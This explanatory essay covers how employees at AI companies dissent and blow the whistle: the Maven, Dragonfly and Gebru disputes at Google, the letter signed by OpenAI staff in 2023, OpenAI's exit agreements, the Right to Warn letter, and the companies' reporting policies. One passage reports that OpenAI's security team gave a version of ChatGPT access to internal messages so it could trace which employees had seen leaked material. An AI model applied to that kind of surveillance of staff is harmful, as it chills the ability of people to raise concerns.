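# Employee disclosure and dissent inside AI companies

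## Ways employees object, and the two questions outsiders ask

Employees of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have objected to many of their employers' decisions, including how long to test a model before release, whether to sell to the military, what to make departing staff sign, and how to treat researchers who study the harms of their products. Dissent is an employee's expressed disagreement with the employer's decisions or practices, inside the company or in public. Disclosure is passing information about those practices to someone outside the normal chain of management, such as a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, and the law protects only some forms of it. An engineer who tells a staff meeting that a contract is a mistake is dissenting but not disclosing anything. If she sends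 the contract to a newspaper, she is disclosing it, and whether the law protects her depends on what it contains and where she works.

### The routes

An unhappy employee has roughly seven ways to object, here in order of exposure.

| Route | Who learns of it | What the employee risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word to a manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | A worse performance rating; being left out of decisions |
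| A report through an internal channel (a hotline, a named officer, a board committee) | The people who run the channel, often with lawyers and human resources | The same, plus a file with the employee's name on it |
| An internal petition | Colleagues and executives, and the press if somebody leaks it | Management can read the list of names |
| A signed public letter | Everyone, future employers included | Discipline or dismissal, above all if the letter touches on confidential work |
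| An anonymous account to a journalist | The journalist knows the source; the public gets only the story | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company traces the leak |
| A complaint to a regulator or legislator | Officials, and often the company once they start asking questions | Retaliation, with legal protection in some cases only |
| A public resignation | Everyone | Salary, shares not yet earned, sometimes the right to criticise the company afterwards |

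The order is rough. A signed letter makes the signer's name public but may reveal no secret, while an anonymous source may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. The quiet routes can also turn out badly. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla after helping to prevent an incident, and then faced retaliation (harm done to an employee for raising a concern) in the form of surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he is still out of work.

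Krupski's case comes from a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which directs insiders to legal and expert advice. The collection covers six people who spoke under their own names and sixteen cases in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside. Shane Jones of Microsoft, for example, objected to violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator and took his complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft kept the product on sale but changed some of its safety features. AIWI found some change at the company in all six named cases. But it chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies for their side, so the collection doesn't show how often speaking out succeeds.

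The sixteen anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. One concerns OpenAI's security team, which reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in leaked news stories.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond to an organisation they are unhappy with. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change things, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes people more willing to choose voice. Six of the seven routes are forms of voice, and resignation is exit.

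Hirschman worried that leaving can undermine complaining. He had in mind cases such as Nigeria's railways, where the customers who cared most about quality left. Their departure did not force an improvement, and it removed the people most likely to complain. The same can happen in a company. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees oppose a contract and 20 of them resign over it. Opponents now make up 80 of 980 employees, about 8 per cent instead of 10, even though nobody has changed their mind. The 20 who left were probably also the readiest to argue, so management faces less opposition.

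However, Hirschman noticed that people who leave publicly are closer to voice than those who leave quietly, since they are still trying to influence the organisation they left. A resignation that reaches the newspapers can embarrass a company and put off recruits, which matters where skilled researchers are scarce. Many people also use both responses in turn. In April 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, criticised the company's handling of staff concerns about military work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) repeated her remarks to Bloomberg that the company had encouraged staff to trust its leadership, "but it's all left very broad". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned in October over the military contracts.

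### Is it true, and how many agree?

Anyone can try a chatbot once it is on sale, but outsiders cannot see how long the company tested it, on which version, what the testers found, or how well the company guards the underlying files. In one example from AIWI's collection, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. They added that when testers still had six months, they discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

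A reader of such a story needs to find out separately whether it is true and how many of the insiders' colleagues see it the same way.

An existence claim is a claim that something happened, or that at least one insider holds a view. "OpenAI cut its safety testing from months to days" is an example. One well-placed source, such as a tester who has the schedules, can establish it. A thousand colleagues who agree with her but have never seen the schedules add very little. A prevalence claim is about what share of staff hold a view, such as "Most of OpenAI's researchers think the testing is now too short." The tester's schedules don't show this. Establishing it requires information about the people who did not speak, who may be frightened, indifferent, uninformed or content, and who look much the same from outside. Those who do speak are a self-selected sample and may differ from the rest.

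The number of employees who object doesn't show whether they are right about the facts, since a lone dissenter may be right and a majority may be angry about something that never happened. Three disputes at Google, all before 2023, show how easily outsiders confuse the two questions.

### Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Maven, a Pentagon programme for interpreting drone footage with machine learning. By early April 2018 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They warned that Google would otherwise struggle to attract and keep talent,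 which was also a threat to leave. By mid-May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures, according to The Washington Times (2018). Some employees did leave, but reports disagree on how many. Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reports a dozen, while Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports dozens.

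Google called the work "non-offensive". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman also said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain itself. His argument is about prevalence, since some of the 4,000 signers might have thought differently a month later, but nobody went back to ask them.

The protest got results quickly. At the start of June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Within a week Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. In October it declined to bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. The protest was only part of the reason for that decision, for which Fortune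 (2018) gave two reasons: doubt about whether the work would fit the principles, and annoyance that the Pentagon would not split the contract among several bidders.

Greene has since argued that the affair was a misunderstanding. In her account, quoted in SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*, Google's software analysed non-live footage for purposes like finding landmines, and staff spread a false rumour that it would aim and fire weapons by itself. The data company Palantir then took over the project, and she says the work grew under Google's successors to include the offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded. "Refusing to engage doesn't change the outcome. It removes you from it," she wrote. This is Hirschman's point about exit, applied to a company instead of a person.

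Greene ran the business that held the contract, so she is not a neutral witness. If she is right about the rumour, many well-informed people believed something untrue, and counting signatures would not have revealed the error. But her account does not address the signers' objection to Google being "in the business of war" at all, which applies even if the work was only analysing drone footage for the Pentagon.

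The principles lasted less than seven years in their original form. Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

### Jack Poulson and Project Dragonfly, 2018

Dragonfly was a Google search app for China, designed to hide results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew of it before The Intercept (2018) exposed it that August from leaked documents. Jack Poulson, whose name is now attached to the affair, was a research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search, and he learned of Dragonfly from the press. The leak had already shown that the project existed, and Poulson added a reasoned objection under his own name.

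Poulson first asked his managers where the company's ethical limits lay. By mid-August he had decided to resign. Colleagues urged him to wait, since Google might still drop the plan. He answered that once Google had decided to launch, he would have no chance of changing its mind, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact". According to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*, he remembers being told at his exit interview that the company could forgive his politics so long as he did not do "something unforgivable, like speaking to the press". He spoke to the press in September, then wrote to US senators two days before Google's chief privacy officer was due to testify to them. His letter went into the congressional record.

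Meanwhile, about 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter asking for an ombudsman and more openness. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018) quotes their complaint that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions" about their own work. Google instead closed off documents about the project and, after leaks from a staff meeting, stopped employees from watching such meetings remotely on their own computers. Anonymous insiders told The Intercept that when a memo by a Dragonfly engineer began to circulate, suggesting that the work was much further along than Google admitted in public, human resources ordered those who had opened it to delete it. Some insiders also told reporters that Google had kept its privacy and security teams out of the project, but the company's director of security and privacy said she had seen nothing of the kind.

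In November a group of employees went public under their own names. They had twelve signatures on a Tuesday morning and nearly 200 by the afternoon, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Workers Openly Ask Bosses To Cancel The Company’s Secret, Censored Search*. "We are among thousands of employees who have raised our voices for months," they wrote in *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly* (2018). Poulson had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. He believed that he was one of only about five people to resign, and called it "incredible how little solidarity there is on this". These claims about how common dissent was differ because each side was counting a different act. Signing the internal letter was fairly easy, and 1.6 per cent of the workforce did it. Signing in public was harder and drew a few hundred. Resigning was hardest. None of these numbers gives the share of staff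 who opposed Dragonfly, because no one asked the other 86,600 employees for their views.

Pichai told a House committee in December that work on the project was limited. In July 2019 another Google executive, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" it, but he did not rule out other products for China (BuzzFeed News, *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated”*). By then Google's own staff, more than 60 human-rights and digital-rights groups and two committees of Congress had put pressure on the company. AIWI is careful not to give Poulson sole credit, and his share would be hard to determine.

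### Timnit Gebru, 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. In November 2020, executives told her to retract it. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues who were campaigning for fairer hiring, "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," and suggesting that they seek pressure from outside the company. Her employment at Google ended days later.

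Gebru says that Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. Platformer printed both of their emails in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. They agree that executives stopped Google's own ethics researchers from publishing a critical paper and that Gebru set conditions for staying. Dean said that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said that more than 30 researchers had seen the paper, that she had told the policy staff about it before writing it, and that the order to retract it came with anonymous criticism she could not answer. Whether Google had good reason to block the paper is a matter of judgement about the paper itself.

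Supporters signed an open letter asking Dean to explain the decision to the ethics team and calling for a commitment to "research integrity and academic freedom" (Fortune, 2020). AIWI reports 7,000 signatures but does not separate Google's staff from outsiders, so the total does not measure opinion inside the company.

Google finished an internal inquiry in February 2021. It would not publish the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), but it promised a simpler process for publishing research and new procedures for sensitive departures, and it tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals. Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. On the same day, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, according to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021).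 Google had been investigating her for copying a large number of files and sharing them outside the company; a source told Axios that she had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. In April, less than five months after Gebru's departure, their manager Samy Bengio resigned, according to Grant, Eidelson and Bass's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (2021). Both women had considered him an ally.

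## November 2023: nearly all of OpenAI's staff sign one letter

Each of the protests at Google drew a minority of the staff, and the signers opposed their own executives. In November 2023, about 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees, including top executives, signed a letter against the board. Outsiders hardly need to guess what the silent employees thought, because there were so few of them, but still have to work out what the signatures meant.

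### The firing and the letter

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was a business controlled by a nonprofit's board, which was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned within hours.

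Staff learned little more over the weekend. Fortune (2023) reported a memo in which the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's safety practices. On Sunday evening the directors replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who was serving as interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, who had once run the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

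Employees were by then signing a letter. Vance, Ludlow and Savov's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* quotes the employees' complaint that they could not work with "people that lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to resign. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd.

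The threat to quit was less firm than many headlines suggested, and someone with no intention of leaving could have signed the letter honestly. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) reports that the signers said they "may" quit, and Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* includes a line saying that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone "should we choose to join".

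Altman was back five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### How the count rose in a day

The first widely reported figure, on Monday 20 November, was 505 signatures out of 700 employees, which Tech Monitor (2023) took from the journalist Kara Swisher. That staff count was too low. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, said about 650 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Decoder (2023), and later reports also use 770. With 770 employees, the 505 signatures represented 66 per cent of the staff, rather than the 72 per cent implied by the early stories.

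McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that the letter had more than 650 signatures by 11:45 a.m. on Monday, more than 700 by 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 by 6:58 p.m. (McKay doesn't give the time zone). The day's final count was 747 of 770 employees, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) gives a total of more than 750 within days.

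So at least 240 people, nearly a third of the signers, added their names after the press reported that most of their colleagues had signed. The other 500 or so signed earlier, many of them overnight. Fortune (2023) reports that the rush began on Sunday evening, when employees heard about Shear.

Senior people helped with the letter. Text messages made public in 2026 as exhibits in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk show Altman asking Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Field reports that Murati was the first to sign. Early on Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer: "Ilya signed our petition." A reporter at Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture-capital investors had helped to draft the letter. McCauley, a director who had voted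 to fire Altman, testified that the directors had heard from others that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

The signatures may still have been sincere, but the letter differed from the Maven petition, whose signers were asking their chief executive to give up a contract he wanted. At OpenAI, an employee who declined to sign was going against the chief technology officer and perhaps the next chief executive.

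### Reasons to sign other than agreement

Money was the most obvious reason to sign. Investors were about to buy shares from employees in a tender offer, an organised sale of existing shares, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so this was a chance for employees to cash in. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune's reporter thought it had almost no chance of going ahead without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to push the directors out.

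The sums were large for ordinary staff too. Sohail reports in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that salaries typically started at $300,000 and came with shares worth about $2 million over four years, or about $500,000 a year. Microsoft had offered to match people's pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the shares they would lose.

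The list of names also put pressure on employees to sign. By Monday night 23 people at OpenAI had not signed, and they stood out, whereas in the Dragonfly protest at Google it was the signers who did. Anyone with a staff directory could work out who the 23 were, and if Altman returned, he would be in charge of them. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. She was on the losing side of the dispute, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who was not on the board, has also spoken of pressure to sign.

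Aschenbrenner did not sign, although he agreed with the letter's main demand, that the directors resign. He objected that the letter did not require their successors to be independent, though the signers had proposed Taylor and Hurd as independent directors.

Employees also had very little information, and some of it was misleading. Murati had given Sutskever screenshots and other material about Altman's conduct, and Sutskever had put his concerns to the directors in a 52-page memo. Toner testified that Murati afterwards seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much those conversations had contributed to the firing. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the case against Altman, but a junior engineer who saw her name at the top of the letter and his further down could reasonably have concluded that the two best-informed people in the company saw no case against him. A signature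 given on that basis may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of whether the board was right.

### What people who signed have said since

In December 2023, Business Insider published the earliest accounts, which came from interviews with current and former employees. Sohail and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) both retell them, so they count as one source. Some employees said they had felt pressured to sign. One called Altman "not the best CEO" but pointed out that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee who was still in touch with people inside described the threat to join Microsoft as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". DailyAI also reports that staff were prepared to leave for other AI start-ups but not for Microsoft, which one of them called "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology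 companies.

Those speakers were anonymous. In May 2026, three signers gave evidence under their own names in Musk's lawsuit, in which he claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter demanding the directors' removal because she was afraid that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A news report reposted by Sarkari Forms quotes her as saying that his return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". According to Piedmont Exedra, she also worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than the ones she had asked to have removed.

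Sutskever similarly said that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026), and he confirmed having written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. On the day he signed, though, he publicly expressed regret. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), and he promised to do all he could to reunite the company. A colleague reading that post would not have guessed how serious his complaints were. His motives are also hard to separate, since saving the company protected the value of his shares. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

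Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In testimony quoted by Field, Toner explained Murati's change of side by saying that she had held back to see "which way the wind would blow", without realizing that she was the wind herself. A more charitable reading is that Murati thought Altman was bad at parts of the job but still preferred him to the replacement on offer, as people often do with their bosses. In 2022 she had written a list of complaints about his management, apparently for Altman himself, and she had gone on working for him for another year.

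Less has been published showing that signers sincerely supported Altman, though that may only be because sincere signers make less interesting stories. An employee who posts as "roon" wrote on 21 November of "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions", a post that Reason (2023) quoted with approval. The resignations on the Friday night are better evidence. The director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned in support of Altman before Microsoft had offered anybody a job and two days before the rush to sign, so neither the offer nor the pressure of a nearly full list can explain their decision.

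### Did the signatures match private views?

The letter demanded that the directors resign and Altman return. Campbell and Sutskever both say they wanted this, though for reasons other than confidence in Altman, so their testimony doesn't show that they signed against their own judgement. Somebody who signed to protect the share sale also wanted the demand met. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure. Here it would apply only to a person who privately preferred the board to hold firm but signed because of what colleagues or managers might think. The anonymous employees who spoke of feeling pressured may have been in that position, or they may have been undecided and disliked being hurried.

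Nobody can tell from the count how many employees signed against their own view. Suppose everyone who wanted the demand met signed the letter. If 700 of the 770 employees wanted it, 47 of the other 70 must have signed against their own view to reach 747 signatures. If only 500 wanted it, 247 of the other 270, or 91 per cent, must have done so. Both cases produce the same total. The second is less likely because it would have taken far more pressure, but employees were under a lot of pressure that weekend.

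The letter shows that about 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees were willing to sign the demand. Much less is known about staff opinion at Google during Dragonfly. The letter does not show that 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff trusted Sam Altman, and three of the best-known signers have given evidence that counts against that claim. It also does not show whether the directors had good reason to fire him. A law firm's inquiry for the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI published no written report of the inquiry.

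An anonymous poll that week, ideally with separate questions about the board and Altman, would have been the best way to learn whether employees signed out of agreement or under pressure. No such poll is publicly known. Later interviews are a poor substitute because people's memories shift to fit how things turned out, and because OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what some former staff could say.

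The order of the signatures would also help show why people signed. Those who signed on Sunday night, when the list was short, had less reason to fear standing out by not signing than those who signed on Monday evening. Money would look like a stronger motive if employees with large shareholdings signed hours before recent recruits with few shares than if both groups signed at the same pace. Comparing signers with non-signers would be nearly useless, because only 23 people didn't sign and some of them may have been on holiday. The published figures are running totals and don't include when each person signed or how many shares they held.

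The other test was whether employees would really leave. The Irish Times reported on 21 November that the directors were prepared to find out, but they gave in almost at once, so nobody learned how many of the 747 signatories would have left.

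## OpenAI's exit agreements, and the policies and laws that followed

During the crisis of November 2023, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that the company asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised never to criticise it. In the spring of 2024 a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, and OpenAI gave up the practice within weeks. The dispute also drew attention to how little protection employees had for reporting dangers that broke no law. They have somewhat more now, though how much depends heavily on where they work and what their job is.

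### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that its paperwork calls units. An employee earns the units gradually, and once they have "vested" she normally thinks of them as hers, like salary already in the bank. OpenAI's paperwork made them depend on one more signature. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the procedure in Vox (2024), using hundreds of pages of leaked documents:

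1. On leaving, the employee received a long set of termination papers. In them she gave up legal claims against OpenAI and promised not to criticise the company for the rest of her life.
2. She had little time to decide. In two cases that Piper checked, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for longer to consult a lawyer.
3. If she had not signed a release within 60 days, she stood to lose all her vested units. A company representative told one person that not signing "could impact your equity".
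4. If she still refused, OpenAI had another threat. It told one former employee who had consulted a lawyer that it would shut him out of future tender offers, so that he would own his units but have no way to sell them.

In return for the promise, the employee got only equity she had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

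The agreement was secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes a clause requiring the employee to keep the terms "completely confidential". Another clause made the employee liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer from a breach. A former researcher who stayed silent about OpenAI because of the agreement could not explain why without breaching it, and new recruits had no way of learning what they would have to sign when they left. After OpenAI released one former employee from the non-disparagement promise, that person realised that announcing the release would reveal the agreement, and asked human resources for permission first.

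Scholl's post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. The figure is rough because it comes from a list of former staff rather than the contracts, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Even so, the agreements would have misled anyone who judged opinion at OpenAI by what its former employees said. Those employees rarely criticised the company in public, which an outsider could easily have taken to mean that they had few complaints.

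It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. One signer, who later worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, commented under the post that fear of the financial penalties had never affected their decisions. The signer had assumed that the promise did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later learned from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The signer thought the ordinary confidentiality agreement mattered more, because it covered anything an employee had seen inside the company, whether or not the employee was criticising anyone.

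### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the exit agreement, and that the equity he was giving up made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, but added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

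Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, and by her account OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known that the exit papers threatened this.

Piper's second article, on 22 May, made that harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those documents contained the 60-day rule and gave OpenAI wide power to cancel units or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter to departing staff that stated the rule plainly. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, and Kwon told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's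 knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's units, but the threat was enough to make most departing employees sign.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered most of them. Piper called it a huge step forward but also wanted OpenAI to commit to never excluding anyone from a tender offer for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. A spokesperson had told her only that former employees had been able to sell at the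 same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. SEC rules forbid companies, whether listed or private, from hindering people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI answered that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, and Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote in August. The SEC has not announced any action.

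### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, had meanwhile organised a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. The signers argued that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that governments and the public do not, and that confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise worries only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks came from conduct that was still legal.

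The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns about risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
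- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They accepted limits on this last freedom. They agreed that employees should first use a company's anonymous process, once an adequate one existed, and should never release more confidential information than necessary.

Thirteen people signed.

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
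| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 (Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 (Ramana Kumar) | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. This fits the signers' complaint that speaking up was risky, although the numbers are very small. Nanda, however, signed under his own name while employed at Google DeepMind, where AIWI reports that he still works and leads a research team.

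The four current employees who signed the letter made up about 0.5% of OpenAI's staff, based on its headcount of 770 in November 2023. Others may have been dissatisfied but reluctant to sign a letter about retaliation, since OpenAI had just been found to have threatened departing employees' vested equity.

OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to an anonymous hotline that had opened in April. Google did not comment. In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's severance agreements had contained similar non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Two of the signers, Saunders and Ziegler, later joined Anthropic.

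Saunders (2024) repeated the argument before a Senate committee that September and attached the letter to his testimony. He told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that companies would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI by themselves.

### What the companies now promise

OpenAI published its internal Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), employees can raise concerns with their manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal team, or use an anonymous hotline. The compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports go to the board's audit committee. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

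Critics object that OpenAI is in effect investigating itself. Transformer points out that reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a dispute went to court. AIWI adds that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

Even with a binding promise, an employee would find it hard to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case as a warning to the staff who remain. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and that uncertainty is enough to worry a colleague with a similar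 complaint.

In July 2025 AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing and AI groups launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign for companies to publish their reporting rules, and then figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Insiders had told AIWI that they did not know or trust their employers' reporting channels. Transformer reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

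According to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and committed to publishing it. No company had agreed to publish the outcomes of reports, so outsiders could not compare how often reports led to changes or to trouble for the people who made them.

The best comparison of the companies' rules comes from their own answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute conducted the survey for its AI Safety Index. Meta did not take part.

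| Company | Is the policy public? | Concerns covered | People protected | Where staff may go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Illegal acts; breaches of the company's safety framework; other credible safety concerns; pressure to suppress concerns | Current employees and contractors | Board, compliance, legal, human resources, an outside party, the authorities |
| Anthropic | Not in full; publication promised | The same, plus misleading statements about AI | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers, people who help a whistleblower | An anonymous internal channel; outside the company if that fails |
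| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct is; other policies are internal | As at Anthropic | As at Anthropic | As at OpenAI, plus an ethics officer |
| xAI | No | Illegal acts only | Not stated | Manager, legal, human resources, the authorities |
| Meta | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

On paper, Google DeepMind offers about as much as any other company. It also told the institute that it acknowledges a report within seven days and reaches an outcome within 90 days. OpenAI and xAI said they had no deadlines, though OpenAI answered before its January 2026 revision. Most of Google's rules are internal, so outsiders have to rely on its description of them.

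xAI's policy is much the narrowest. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous, and cannot name a law that the company is breaking, has no claim on it.

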